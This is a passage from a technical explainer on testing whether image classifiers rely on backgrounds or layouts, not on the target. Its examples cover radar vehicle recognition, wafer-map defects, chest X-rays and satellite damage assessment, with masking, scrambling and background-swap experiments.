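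5. Reverse the mask so that only the target is visible, then train and test again. This is the target-only test.
6. Train one more network on the masks alone, with no image behind them. This is the mask-position control.

For a class without a target, such as the empty forest, the mask has to go where a tank might have been. Otherwise the classifier could predict the label from the presence of a mask.

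The mask needs a fixed size because a hole cut along the target's outline still shows the target's shape. The mask's position can also reveal the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that must decide whether an object is on the left or right of an image. Masking the object removes all its pixels, but a retrained network can still get the answer from the location of the hole.

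They express the problem in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. For a class C, a mask M and a masked image x′,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is all the information the masked image gives about the class, which limits the accuracy a network can reach. On the right, the first term is what the visible pixels add once the mask is known, and the second is what the mask gives by itself. The last term is what the mask would add once the masked image is known. If the hidden pixels all have a reserved value, such as pure black, anyone can read the mask off the image. The last term is then zero, so the left side includes all the information the mask gives about the class.

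If the mask has the same size and position in every image, I(C; M) is zero and the result depends only on the visible pixels. If the targets are off-centre, a mask of fixed size hides the target's size, but the mask's position may still be informative. The mask-position control measures how much accuracy a network can get from that position.

This control is especially important for forms. Suppose a developer hides the total on every receipt to see whether a classifier can still spot altered receipts. The position of the total depends on the shop's template, so the mask's position partly identifies the shop. A high score on the masked receipts would then be partly due to the mask, though it would also confirm that the template predicts the label.

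### Radar images of vehicles

Synthetic aperture radar sends microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, surrounded by weaker echoes from the ground, called clutter. Since the 1990s, the standard test for programs that recognise vehicles in these images has been MSTAR, a public American collection with ten types of military vehicle. Networks usually train on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and are tested on images taken at 15 degrees, where they now score about 99%.

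*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) examined how much of this score a network can reach without seeing the vehicle. Shaya used ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network already trained on ordinary photographs, trained it three times on each kind of input, and averaged the results. The network was right 99.1% of the time with whole images, which were 128 pixels on each side. Shaya then set the central 96 by 96 pixels of each image to zero, leaving only a frame 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

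Leftover parts of the vehicle or its shadow probably don't explain this. Hiding a smaller, 64-pixel square gave 74.9% accuracy, so leaving the extra ring of ground next to the vehicle visible made little difference. Overall brightness doesn't explain it either, because Shaya adjusted the contrast of each image using only its visible pixels. A small network trained from scratch showed the same effect more weakly, scoring 80.6% on whole images, 61.8% on the 16-pixel frame, and 39.9% when the frame was only 8 pixels wide.

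These results confirm a weakness researchers found long before. Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with showing in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods did well on MSTAR by using clutter shared by the training and test images. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, note that most of the public images come from a single location. The ground may therefore have worked like the rocks and bushes in front of a camera trap, although the collection details that could settle this aren't public. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, trace part of the cue to the strength of the vehicle's echoes relative to the ground's, which is similar in the training and test images. When they randomly varied this ratio, the ground contributed less to the predictions, but large networks still picked up its texture.

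A classifier that relies on the cue loses almost no accuracy on the standard test, because the training and test images share that cue. The cue can also distort comparisons between methods. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that some methods crop the images and others don't, so the methods have different amounts of background available.

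Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR as a harder replacement. It has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, and the vehicles aren't centred. Shaya ran the same tests on it, using a square of 80 pixels centred on each vehicle's box. The table gives the accuracy in per cent. The two right-hand columns come from a separate experiment in which the network trained on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and was tested on factory, urban and woodland scenes.

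| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | Simple scenes (training) | Cluttered scenes (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Mask position only | not needed | 5.2 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Chance level | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

On the random split, the background alone gives 63.3% accuracy, about 25 times chance. The position of the mask gives only 5.2%, so it can't account for much of that. Collecting images in several scenes therefore did not remove the confound. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues split the images at random. Shaya warns that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split puts some of them in training and others in the test. A network could then recognise the exact patch of ground where a vehicle stood.

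The change of scene supports this explanation. Background-only accuracy falls from 75.6% on the training scenes to 6.9% on new ones, barely above the accuracy from the mask's position alone. The network had learned how particular places look, which didn't help it anywhere else. Including the background in training also made the network less accurate on new scenes. The network trained on whole images was right 22.8% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the one trained on vehicles alone, which was more accurate in all three new scenes.

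However, the confound explains only part of the failure. Even with the background hidden, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 30.8%, so most of the loss remained. The median box around a vehicle is 45 by 45 pixels, less than a third of the area of the visible square, so the vehicle-only images still contain a lot of ground. The echoes from a vehicle may also change when it stands next to a wall or under trees. Despite the 8-point gain, these results don't suggest that removing the background would fix the classifier.

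### The radar foundation model

SARATR-X is a foundation model, a network trained on a large, general collection of data and then adapted to particular tasks. It learned from about 180,000 radar images by predicting hidden parts of them. Shaya tested whether a network trained this way would rely more on the vehicle than ConvNeXt did, which had first been trained on photographs.

On whole images, the two models were almost equal, at 99.1% each on MSTAR and 91.3% against 90.8% on ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X beat ConvNeXt in every run, scoring 79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X, the foundation model, relies more on the background, perhaps because filling in hidden parts of radar images teaches a network a lot about terrain. Shaya did not test that explanation, and used only one foundation model with one training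 recipe.

The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Both networks were retrained on images without vehicles, so the scores show that SARATR-X can extract more from the ground when there is nothing else to use, but not how much it uses the ground when the vehicle is visible. Accuracy on new scenes is better evidence of that. Hiding the background raised it by 9.3 points for SARATR-X, from 16.8% to 26.1%, and by 8 points for ConvNeXt, a small difference relative to the variation between training runs. The safer conclusion is that training on radar images did not eliminate reliance on the background.

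A background-only score depends on the network as well as the data. With the same square hidden on MSTAR, the small network reached 61.8%, ConvNeXt 73.3% and SARATR-X 79.2%. The score is therefore a minimum for how much the background reveals. A chance-level result means that this network found no usable cue, but a stronger network might find one.

### Photographs and blank corners

The test gives similar results on everyday photographs. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9, a collection of images in nine broad classes such as dog, bird, fish and vehicle. They hid the object by covering it with a black box, by filling that box with copies of the surrounding background, or by blacking out the object along its outline. Networks trained on these images were right about 40% to 50% of the time, against a chance level of 11%. The outline version is a less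 strict test because the silhouette still shows the object's shape.

Much of the background in ImageNet-9 is real context. Fish are usually in water, so a classifier that uses the water may do well on many new photographs. Lior Shamir and colleagues tested for a different kind of cue by keeping only tiny regions that look blank or meaningless to a person. In *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, Model and Shamir (2015) cut a 20-by-20-pixel square from the centre of every image in nine standard collections. They computed 2,885 measures of texture, edges and brightness from each square and labelled it by its similarity to the training squares. Accuracy was above chance in all nine collections, though only slightly in some. In PASCAL, a collection of varied photographs, accuracy was 7.6%, compared with 5.3% by chance.

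A square from the centre can contain part of the object, and a computer may recognise the object's colour or material when a person can't. Stronger evidence comes from NEC Animals, a collection of 60 objects photographed against a standard background. The researchers took the square from the bottom right corner, which contained only background. Accuracy was 33.7%, against a chance level of 1.7%, and rose to 45.5% with a larger corner of 200 by 200 pixels.

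Model and Shamir also used a control to test whether the squares contained information about the objects. They trained on squares from car and animal images in one collection and tested on squares from the same two classes in another. Accuracy was 62.7% to 72.6% within a collection but only 48.4% to 52.1% across collections, where guessing would give 50%. The useful signal was therefore specific to each collection, perhaps to its cameras or lighting, and not to cars and animals in general. Adding this control to a background-only test helps separate context that holds elsewhere from traces of the collection process.

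Neural networks use such traces too. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) reports earlier results from Dhar and Shamir, who trained networks on small background squares. On Yale Faces B, a set of portraits, the network identified the person 87.8% of the time from squares containing no part of the face, against 3.57% by chance. On Kvasir, a set of images from inside the digestive tract, accuracy was 30.75%, against 12.5% by chance.

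Many layouts have no blank corner to cut out, and hiding the target may destroy the arrangement needed to interpret the rest of the image. Erukude and colleagues propose filtering the whole image instead, because this should affect visible content and traces of the camera differently. One such filter uses a Fourier transform, which describes an image by its repeating patterns. On a wafer map, a developer can change the failed dies to working ones, as Tolani did, which leaves the grid intact.

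### Auditing the data and auditing the model

Most of the results so far come from networks trained on masked images, and they show whether anything outside the target predicts the label. A developer who has already trained a classifier on whole images also wants to know whether that classifier uses the cue. The 73.3% on MSTAR doesn't show this, because the network that achieved it had never received an image of a vehicle from the collection.

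The target-only score also doesn't show which cue a network trained on whole images uses. On MSTAR, accuracy is 98.5% with the vehicle alone and 73.3% with the background alone, so the images contain two usable cues. A network trained on whole images could reach 99.1% by using mostly the vehicle or a mixture of both. A low target-only score would show that the visible part of the target isn't enough for accurate classification with that network and that amount of data.

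To audit a finished model, the developer leaves its weights unchanged and masks only the test images. Xiao and colleagues did this with networks trained on whole photographs, and their results show how much the two audits can differ. ResNet-50, a standard network, correctly classified 43.6% of background-only images when trained on the nine broad classes. When trained on the full ImageNet collection, which has a thousand classes, it classified 17.8% correctly, not far above chance (11%). Both versions were tested on the same images, but the first relied much more on the backgrounds. The researchers found no evidence that either the finer classes or the larger number of images caused the difference.

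In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) combined the two audits on medical images. They prepared five versions of each chest X-ray: the whole image, two with the lungs hidden, and two showing only the lungs. In each pair, one mask followed the outline of the lungs and the other followed a box around them. They trained networks on each version and tested each network on all five. They scored each network by the area under the curve, the probability that it ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

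When the training and test masks matched, the networks scored between 0.85 and 0.93 at detecting fluid around the lungs, even with the lungs hidden. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth and sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72, so the images without lungs contained information beyond those facts. Some of that information could be legitimate, because fluid can show beyond the outline of the lungs, and an enlarged heart, another of the five conditions, lies partly outside it. The researchers therefore also asked a radiology resident to diagnose masked images, to check whether legitimate signs remained.

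The networks trained on whole X-rays were more accurate with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible, for all five conditions. This suggests that they used something outside the lungs. The same procedure gave a more reassuring result on photographs of the retina. The target there was the optic disc, which doctors examine for signs of glaucoma. Networks trained and tested without the disc scored 0.58 when the mask followed the disc's outline and 0.44 when the mask was a box, so the rest of the image gave them little or no useful information. Networks trained and tested on the disc alone scored 0.78, compared with 0.68 for whole images.

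### Why masking at test time can mislead

Networks are usually not trained on images with a black square in them. If a network misclassifies such an image, the cause may be the loss of the hidden pixels or the presence of the square itself.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network of the same design trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.5% on them. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, and the first network failed because the images were so unlike its training data.

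The errors can also be systematic. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small square patches of photographs and found that a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton" because it was responding to the pattern of black squares. Once they hid about a quarter of the image, most of its predictions had little to do with what was still visible. Its predictions changed quickly even when they hid the least important parts first.

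In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021) trained a network on whole MSTAR radar images, then blacked out the vehicle, its shadow or the ground in the test images. According to Shaya, accuracy fell from 98% to 27% without the vehicle and to 33% without the ground. The network may have relied on the ground, or it may have failed without it because it had never received a vehicle surrounded by black. The vehicle itself contains enough information for high accuracy, since Shaya's network reached 98.5% when it trained on vehicles with little ground around them.

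Accuracy that remains after masking is therefore better evidence than accuracy that is lost. If a trained network still scores well above chance with the target hidden, and the mask-position control is near chance, then confusion is an unlikely explanation and the network must have learned something about the background. It may still use the background only when the target is missing. Swapping the backgrounds of ordinary images, which Xiao and colleagues also did, tests this more directly, and a later section covers it.

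Developers can make the masked images less strange to the network. When Jain and colleagues retrained networks on photographs with half the patches hidden at random, hiding patches in the test changed far fewer predictions. Developers can also use a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and can process any subset of them. They can then leave out the patches that contain the target instead of painting over them. When Jain and colleagues left out patches in this way, the transformer mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related class. If neither option is practical, developers can repeat the test with black, grey and blurred fillings as a rough check. A result that changes with the filling is weak evidence about the target.

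Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar images but produces a different network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that scores from this procedure partly reflect the structure of the data, independently of the model under study. This is useful for auditing the data, though it would be a flaw in an audit of the model. A developer with limited time can start with the retrained test, since a classifier can't learn a background cue that its training images don't contain. If the score is well above chance, the next step is to test the finished classifier.

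## Scrambling a layout step by step

A mask can hide an object such as a tank, but masking an arrangement also removes the parts that form it. A developer can instead keep the parts and scramble their arrangement. On a wafer map, this means moving the failed dies to random places on the disc, which preserves the number of failures but destroys any ring or scratch. If a network trained on the scrambled maps still predicts the defect well, it is using something other than the defect's shape.

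A more informative approach is to make several versions of each layout, each keeping more of the arrangement than the one before, and train the same kind of network from scratch on each version. The rise in score from one version to the next estimates how much the restored information helps. Tolani made such a series for wafer maps, starting with the blank grids described earlier.

### Eight defects and their causes

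WM-811K is a public collection of 811,457 wafer maps from real production lines. People have labelled 172,950 of them, and 25,519 of those show one of eight defect patterns. The table's map counts for each class come from *MM-WAE* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), and the typical causes come from *Bridging Quantum Computing Paradigms toward Semiconductor Yield* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026).

| Class | Where the failed dies are | Typical cause | Maps |
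|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-Ring | Around the whole edge | Faulty temperature control | 9,680 |
| Edge-Loc | Along one part of the edge | Uneven heating, impurities from a valve | 5,189 |
| Center | In the middle | Irregular radio-frequency power or liquid flow | 4,294 |
| Loc | In one cluster away from the edge | Vacuum leak, poor pump, vibration | 3,593 |
| Scratch | Along a line | Damage from robots, handling or polishing | 1,193 |
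| Random | Scattered | Abnormal vacuum, gas or fluid eruption | 866 |
| Donut | In a ring with an open middle | Residue left after cleaning | 555 |
| Near-full | Almost everywhere | Rupture of the light-sensitive coating | 149 |

Engineers use the label to decide which part of the production line to inspect. Kim and colleagues point out that an Edge-Loc cluster can look like a scratch, but the cluster calls for adjusting a heating step, while the scratch calls for checking the equipment that moves the wafers. A classifier that relied on the grid would tend to name the fault a product usually has, so it would be wrong when that product developed a different one.

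### Keeping related wafers together

Factories process wafers in lots, usually of 25, and wafers from one lot often have similar defects. *WM-Graph* (Yang, Zeng and Wang, 2024) shows six consecutive wafers from one lot whose patterns clearly belong together, although the official definitions would divide them among three classes. If some of these wafers were in the training set and others in the test set, a network could score well by recognising the lot's pattern.

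The split supplied with WM-811K already separates lots, but Tolani found 92 maps that appeared on both sides. To prevent this, Tolani put all wafers from a lot into one group and merged any groups that shared a map. If lot 1 shares a map with lot 2, and lot 2 shares another with lot 3, all three lots stay together. Tolani also dropped three pairs of identical maps with conflicting labels. The remaining 25,513 maps formed 7,952 groups.

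Tolani divided the groups into three parts and used each part in turn as the test set, so every map was in the test set once and no network was tested on a group it had trained on. For each test set and each of the four versions of the maps, Tolani trained three networks with different random starting weights, for a total of 36 training runs.

### Four versions of the same map

The first version is the blank grid. The second has the original number of failures, placed at random across the wafer. For the third, Tolani divided the wafer into eight rings of equal width and shuffled the failures only within each ring. This preserves the number of failed dies at each distance from the centre but breaks up lines and clusters. The fourth version is the original map.

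Macro-F1 rose from 0.383 with the grid alone to 0.580 with the number of failures, 0.744 with their distance from the centre and 0.856 with their exact positions. Resampling the groups gave 95% confidence intervals that extended at most about 0.02 on either side of these scores. The four versions ranked in the same order for all three sets of starting weights.

To interpret the first score, we need to know what a program could achieve without looking at the map. Suppose it guesses each class as often as that class occurs. Edge-Ring makes up a share p of about 38% of the maps. Of the maps the program calls Edge-Ring, 38% therefore really are Edge-Ring, and the program also finds 38% of the true Edge-Ring maps. Precision and recall are both p, so

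F1 = (2 × p × p) / (p + p) = p

The same holds for every class. The eight shares add up to 1, so their average is 1/8, or 0.125. No other way of guessing without the image has a higher expected macro-F1. Always answering "Edge-Ring", for example, would give 38% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 0.069, because the other seven classes would each have an F1 of zero. The network trained on blank grids beat both benchmarks, with 55.2% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.383.

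### Which defects need which information

Scores differ greatly between the classes, which the averages don't show. In the table below, the first column of scores is the F1 a program would get for each class by labeling every map as that class, calculated from the class sizes. The other score columns are Tolani's results.

| Class | Same label for every map | Grid only | Shuffled over the wafer | Shuffled within rings | Original |
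|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-Ring | 0.550 | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.943 | 0.972 |
| Edge-Loc | 0.338 | 0.344 | 0.462 | 0.706 | 0.851 |
| Center | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.710 | 0.917 | 0.955 |
| Loc | 0.247 | 0.225 | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.766 |
| Scratch | 0.089 | 0.207 | 0.276 | 0.348 | 0.699 |
| Random | 0.066 | 0.287 | 0.602 | 0.754 | 0.893 |
| Donut | 0.043 | 0.325 | 0.409 | 0.773 | 0.825 |
| Near-full | 0.012 | 0.051 | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.889 |

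The grid is most informative for Edge-Ring and Center, which together contribute more than half of its macro-F1. For Edge-Loc and Loc, it does about as well as giving every map the same label. A developer worried about the grid should therefore check Edge-Ring first, because the network scored 0.900 on that class using images with no failed dies. Tolani says distance from the centre matters for Edge-Ring, but restoring the distance information raised the class's score only from 0.892 to 0.943.

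Recognizing Scratch depends on the exact positions of the failures. Its score reached only 0.348 when the number of failures in each ring was correct, then doubled to 0.699 when the line itself was restored. Some of the remaining error may come from the labels. *Zero-Shot Multi-Class Wafer Map Classification with Rule-Ordered Prompts for Large Multimodal Models* (2026) gives an example labelled Scratch whose failures form a short mark touching the edge, so edge defect or local cluster would be an equally plausible label.

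Near-full at first scored as expected, since the number of failures almost defines the class. Its score then fell from 0.948 to 0.889 as more of the arrangement returned. The original map contains the same number of failures as the shuffled one, so no information was lost. The network made worse use of it, perhaps because, as Tolani suggests, shuffling evens out irregularities. With only 149 maps in the class, the drop may also be partly due to chance. Either way, the ladder measures how much one network design can learn from about 13,600 training maps, which may be less than the maps contain.

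The size of each gain also depends on the order of the steps. Once the grid was known, the number of failures added 0.197 to macro-F1, distance from the centre added another 0.164, and exact position added the last 0.112. Most of the target has returned by the third version, because the number of failures in each ring already describes much of the shape of a Donut or an Edge-Ring. The smaller gain from exact position therefore doesn't show that the defect's shape matters least.

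### What the grid score leaves open

Tolani deliberately allowed the same grids to occur in the training and test data, to measure how much the grids reveal about the defect. After the failures are erased, two wafers with the same grid become identical images, even if they come from different lots. The network could therefore work like a lookup table that gives each familiar grid its most common defect. It would probably score lower on grids missing from training, which a split by template (covered in a later section) would test.

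The lookup table might still be useful if some products really are prone to certain defects. But the link may instead exist because several lots of one product passed through the same faulty oven, in which case it would disappear once the oven was repaired. A factory could check by mapping every wafer of the same products over the following months, including those without defects, and comparing how often each product has each defect.

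Whether a classifier trained on the original maps uses the grid is a separate question. Language-model researchers have studied in detail this difference between what the data contain and what a model uses. In one common task, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Programs trained on the second sentence alone do surprisingly well, because the people who wrote the sentences tended to use certain words for certain labels.

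In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained one model on only the second sentence of each pair and another on both sentences. On a standard dataset, the first was right 70% of the time and the other 91%. They then rewrote the first sentence in 300 examples so that the correct label changed while the second sentence stayed the same. A model that relied only on the second sentence would have kept its old answer. The model trained on both gave the new correct answer in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, and in 42% for the sixth. It had learned to use the first sentence, although it could often have predicted the label in the training data from the second alone.

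Other collections gave different results. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) replaced one part of the input with the same part of a random other example and counted how often the prediction changed, as it nearly always should have. On SQuAD 2.0, which has questions about short texts, a model trained on the questions alone scored 98.5%, yet models trained on both parts changed their answers at least 97.6% of the time when the text was swapped. On MNLI, which has sentence pairs, a model trained on one sentence scored only 61.7%, but models trained on both changed their answers as little as 46.9% of the time. The score from part of the input was therefore a poor guide to what the models trained on both parts used.

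A low score on part of the input can also mislead, because a classifier may still be using a confound. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that some trivial patterns are visible only when both parts of the input are present. On wafers, the grid alone scores 0.207 for Scratch. But if one product's scratches always started at the same die, a classifier could memorise that combination of grid and position without learning what a scratch looks like.

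### Swapping the grids

Exchanging grids would show whether a trained classifier uses them. The developer trains a network on the original maps, freezes its weights, and then copies a scratch from one map onto the grid of a product whose training maps mostly show Edge-Ring. If the network still predicts "Scratch", it is following the failures. If its prediction often changes to "Edge-Ring", it is relying at least partly on the grid.

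Dies differ in size between products, which complicates copying. A scratch ten dies long on one grid might cover only four on another. The developer can preserve each failure's position relative to the centre and edge of the wafer, and choose grids with dies of similar size. As a control, the developer should also copy each scratch onto a grid that isn't linked to any particular defect. If predictions change just as often on the control grid, the copying has damaged the pattern. A shift towards the new grid's usual defect is evidence of a shortcut only if it is larger than the shift in the control.

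Giving the finished classifier blank grids would be easier but less informative. Any errors might occur because the images are unfamiliar, which is also a problem with masking at test time.

### Scrambled photographs

Researchers have also scrambled photographs to find out how much classifiers depend on arrangement. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network called BagNet. It scores each small patch of an image separately for every class and averages the scores, so rearranging the patches would make no difference. With patches 33 pixels wide, its top five guesses from a thousand classes included the correct label for 87.6% of photographs. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012.

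BagNet scores every patch, so the developer can look up which patches it relied on. For the tench, a large freshwater fish, these often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding their catch. The fingers are a confound, and the developer can find them this way without having suspected them.

BagNet tests the data, because its accuracy is a lower bound on how much local patches reveal about the label. To test a finished model, Brendel and Bethge gave VGG-16, an ordinary network, images that kept the local textures of photographs but scrambled their overall shapes. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of these images hard to recognise. The scrambling procedure doesn't work for some newer network designs, so it can't be used to compare them.

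In their suppression study, Burgert and colleagues scrambled images more simply, cutting each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffling the squares. They showed photographs from 16 broad classes to 20 people for a fifth of a second each, and gave the same images to the networks. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

| | 3 × 3 squares shuffled | 6 × 6 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed |
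|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

Coarse shuffling did little harm and fine shuffling did a lot, so the researchers concluded that the networks relied more on local shapes than on texture. But a square in the 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than the patches from which BagNet recognises most photographs, so much of the information needed was probably still present. Because the networks had not been retrained on shuffled images, some of the harm may have come from the unfamiliar seams between squares. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such seams can affect the result, and that some modern training methods alter images in similar ways. The modern network may have done better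 partly because it was trained on such altered images.

Shuffling also can't show whether a network is able to use arrangement when no other cue is enough. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested this with pairs of generated images made from the same 16 square patches. The patches might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A model gets credit only if it identifies both, so guessing among the nine classes would succeed about 1% of the time. Two models of the same size scored 76.4% and 75.0% on ordinary photographs but identified both images in 23.6% and 77.8% of pairs, respectively. BagNet scored close to chance. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to whether a classifier can use arrangement, which is a concern for anyone who uses it to choose a network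 for layouts.

Square patches scramble many layouts poorly. A square cut from the rim of a wafer map still contains part of the curved edge, so a network could recognise an edge defect after shuffling. On a receipt, the cuts would run through letters and digits. Tolani moved whole dies instead, which left no seams and made it clear what each version preserved. A developer who classifies receipts could do the same with whole words. The lowest step would again be the template alone, with every word replaced by a grey bar of the same size. The next step would shuffle the words over all the places where words are printed, the third would shuffle them only within each line, and the last would restore the original.

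## Moving the target into different surroundings

A classifier that recognises cows by the grass will change its answer if somebody cuts a cow out of a pasture photo and pastes it onto a beach. The cow's pixels are identical in both pictures, so either the new surroundings or the pasting must have caused the change. This test leaves the whole target in view, and a developer can run it on a finished classifier without training anything.

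1. Take test images that the classifier labels correctly and cut out the target along its outline.
2. Paste each target into surroundings that usually go with a different label, and count how often the prediction changes.
3. Paste the same targets into new surroundings that usually go with their own label, and count again.
4. Subtract the share of changed predictions in step 3 from the share in step 2.

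Step 3 is the control. If 30% of the cows lose their label on sand and 12% lose it on a different pasture, the kind of ground accounts for about 18 points, and the other 12 would have been lost anyway. Recording the new labels also helps. If a cow on sand is labeled "camel", that suggests the ground caused the change, while "piano" suggests that the editing disrupted the classification.

### The background gap

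Xiao and colleagues used this kind of control in 2020. Besides hiding the objects in ImageNet-9, they pasted each object onto a background from another picture of the same class, or onto one from a randomly chosen class. The background gap is the difference between the two results:

background gap = accuracy on same-class backgrounds − accuracy on random-class backgrounds

The table gives their results for ResNet-50, in per cent, with the gap in points.

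| Training images | Original pictures | Same-class background | Random-class background | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine broad classes | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |
| Full ImageNet, a thousand classes | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |

The control is needed because a network can lose accuracy even when the new backgrounds come from the right class. The network trained on all of ImageNet lost 13.9 points this way. A developer who compared only the original pictures with the random backgrounds would find losses of 20.7 and 19.9 points, and wrongly conclude that the two networks depend on the background about equally. Across all the networks tested, the gap in accuracy between right-class and random backgrounds was 12.6 to 22.0 points after training on nine classes and 6.0 to 13.6 points after training on all of ImageNet. These networks are old, but this definition of the gap is still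 useful.

In the same paper, Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. They searched many backgrounds for the worst one, so this figure doesn't estimate how often an ordinary change of scene causes an error.

### Buildings among the wrong neighbours

In their study of disaster images, Guo and colleagues apply the test to a layout. Their main collection, xBD, pairs satellite images from before and after 19 disasters. Its labels sort buildings into four levels: no damage, minor damage, major damage and destroyed. The researchers tested nine models covering the field's main designs and scored them all on the same building outlines. The models' overall scores were similar, with macro-F1 between 0.786 and 0.822.

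They then grouped the 53,850 test buildings by how closely each matched its neighbours, the other buildings whose centres lay within 64 pixels (about 30 metres).

| Group | Definition | Buildings | Result across the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant | At least 75% of neighbours have the same damage level | 43,056 | 94–96% given the right level |
| Isolated damaged | Damaged, with fewer than 25% of neighbours damaged | 704 | 50–68% recognised as damaged |
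| Isolated intact | Intact, with at least 75% of neighbours damaged | 544 | 57–78% recognised as intact |
| Level-discordant | Damaged, with at least 25% of neighbours damaged but fewer than 25% at the same level | 694 | 38–47% given the right level |

The remaining buildings had mixed neighbours or none. The three groups of exceptions make up 3.6% of the test set, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose only 3.6 points of accuracy.

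Models that found more of the isolated damage also tended to mislabel more isolated intact buildings as damaged. Guo and colleagues therefore averaged each model's accuracy on the damaged buildings and its accuracy on the intact ones. The averages ranged from 61% to 67%, where a model that gives every building the same label would get 50%. The model with the highest macro-F1, which won a public competition, came fifth on this average.

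The groups show where the errors occur but not why, because a single damaged house may simply be harder to recognise than a ruined block. To separate this explanation from an effect of the surroundings, the researchers moved buildings. They sampled 500 concordant buildings for each direction, cut out each one with a 4-pixel rim, and pasted it onto open ground in another image, in both the before and the after picture. Each new site had at least four labelled neighbours, either all intact or all with major damage or worse. The pasted building covered no other building, so the neighbours' labels stayed correct.

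The results cover only the seven models that don't need building outlines as input, and only disasters other than floods. When the researchers moved intact buildings among damaged ones, the models called 73% to 87% of the intact buildings damaged. When they moved damaged buildings among intact ones, the models recognised the damage in only 11% to 23% of cases. Every model was thus at least three times as likely to report damage for an intact building among damaged ones as for a damaged building among intact ones. When the researchers removed the building and kept only its damaged surroundings, the models still assigned a damage level to 56% to 89% of the empty sites.

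The models recognised 11% to 23% of damaged buildings after a move, but 50% to 68% of real isolated damaged buildings, so the results for moved buildings are not error rates for real disasters. One reason for the gap may be that a moved building's new neighbours were all undamaged, whereas a real isolated damaged building can have a few damaged neighbours. The pasting may also have made the buildings harder to classify.

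### Rare damage that looks different

The neighbourhood explains only some of the errors on real exceptions. Guo and colleagues trained a tight-crop model, which receives the building and a 4-pixel rim with everything else set to zero. Its macro-F1 was 0.744, compared with 0.785 for a similar model that also receives the surroundings, so the surroundings contain useful information.

As expected, moving a building hardly affected the tight-crop model. It still recognised 90% to 91% of damaged buildings placed among intact ones, and mislabelled only 4% to 5% of intact buildings as damaged when they were placed among damaged ones. A model can therefore classify most of the buildings correctly from their own appearance.

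But on real isolated damage, the tight-crop model did no better, recognising 56.6% compared with 58.4% for the model that saw the surroundings. The tight-crop model missed 38% to 46% of isolated destroyed buildings, six to seven times the share it missed among destroyed buildings in destroyed blocks. Neighbouring buildings can't have caused these misses, because they weren't in the model's input. Guo and colleagues suggest that isolated damage is rare in training, with 4,742 examples, and may look different from the spread-out debris of a destroyed block.

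The crop did help with isolated intact buildings, raising the share recognised as intact from 75.4% to 83.5%. Hiding the street removed many false alarms but didn't help the classifier detect the damage it had missed. A developer who had only the table of groups might blame the street for both kinds of error and wrongly expect the crop to fix both.

### When the surroundings belong to the label

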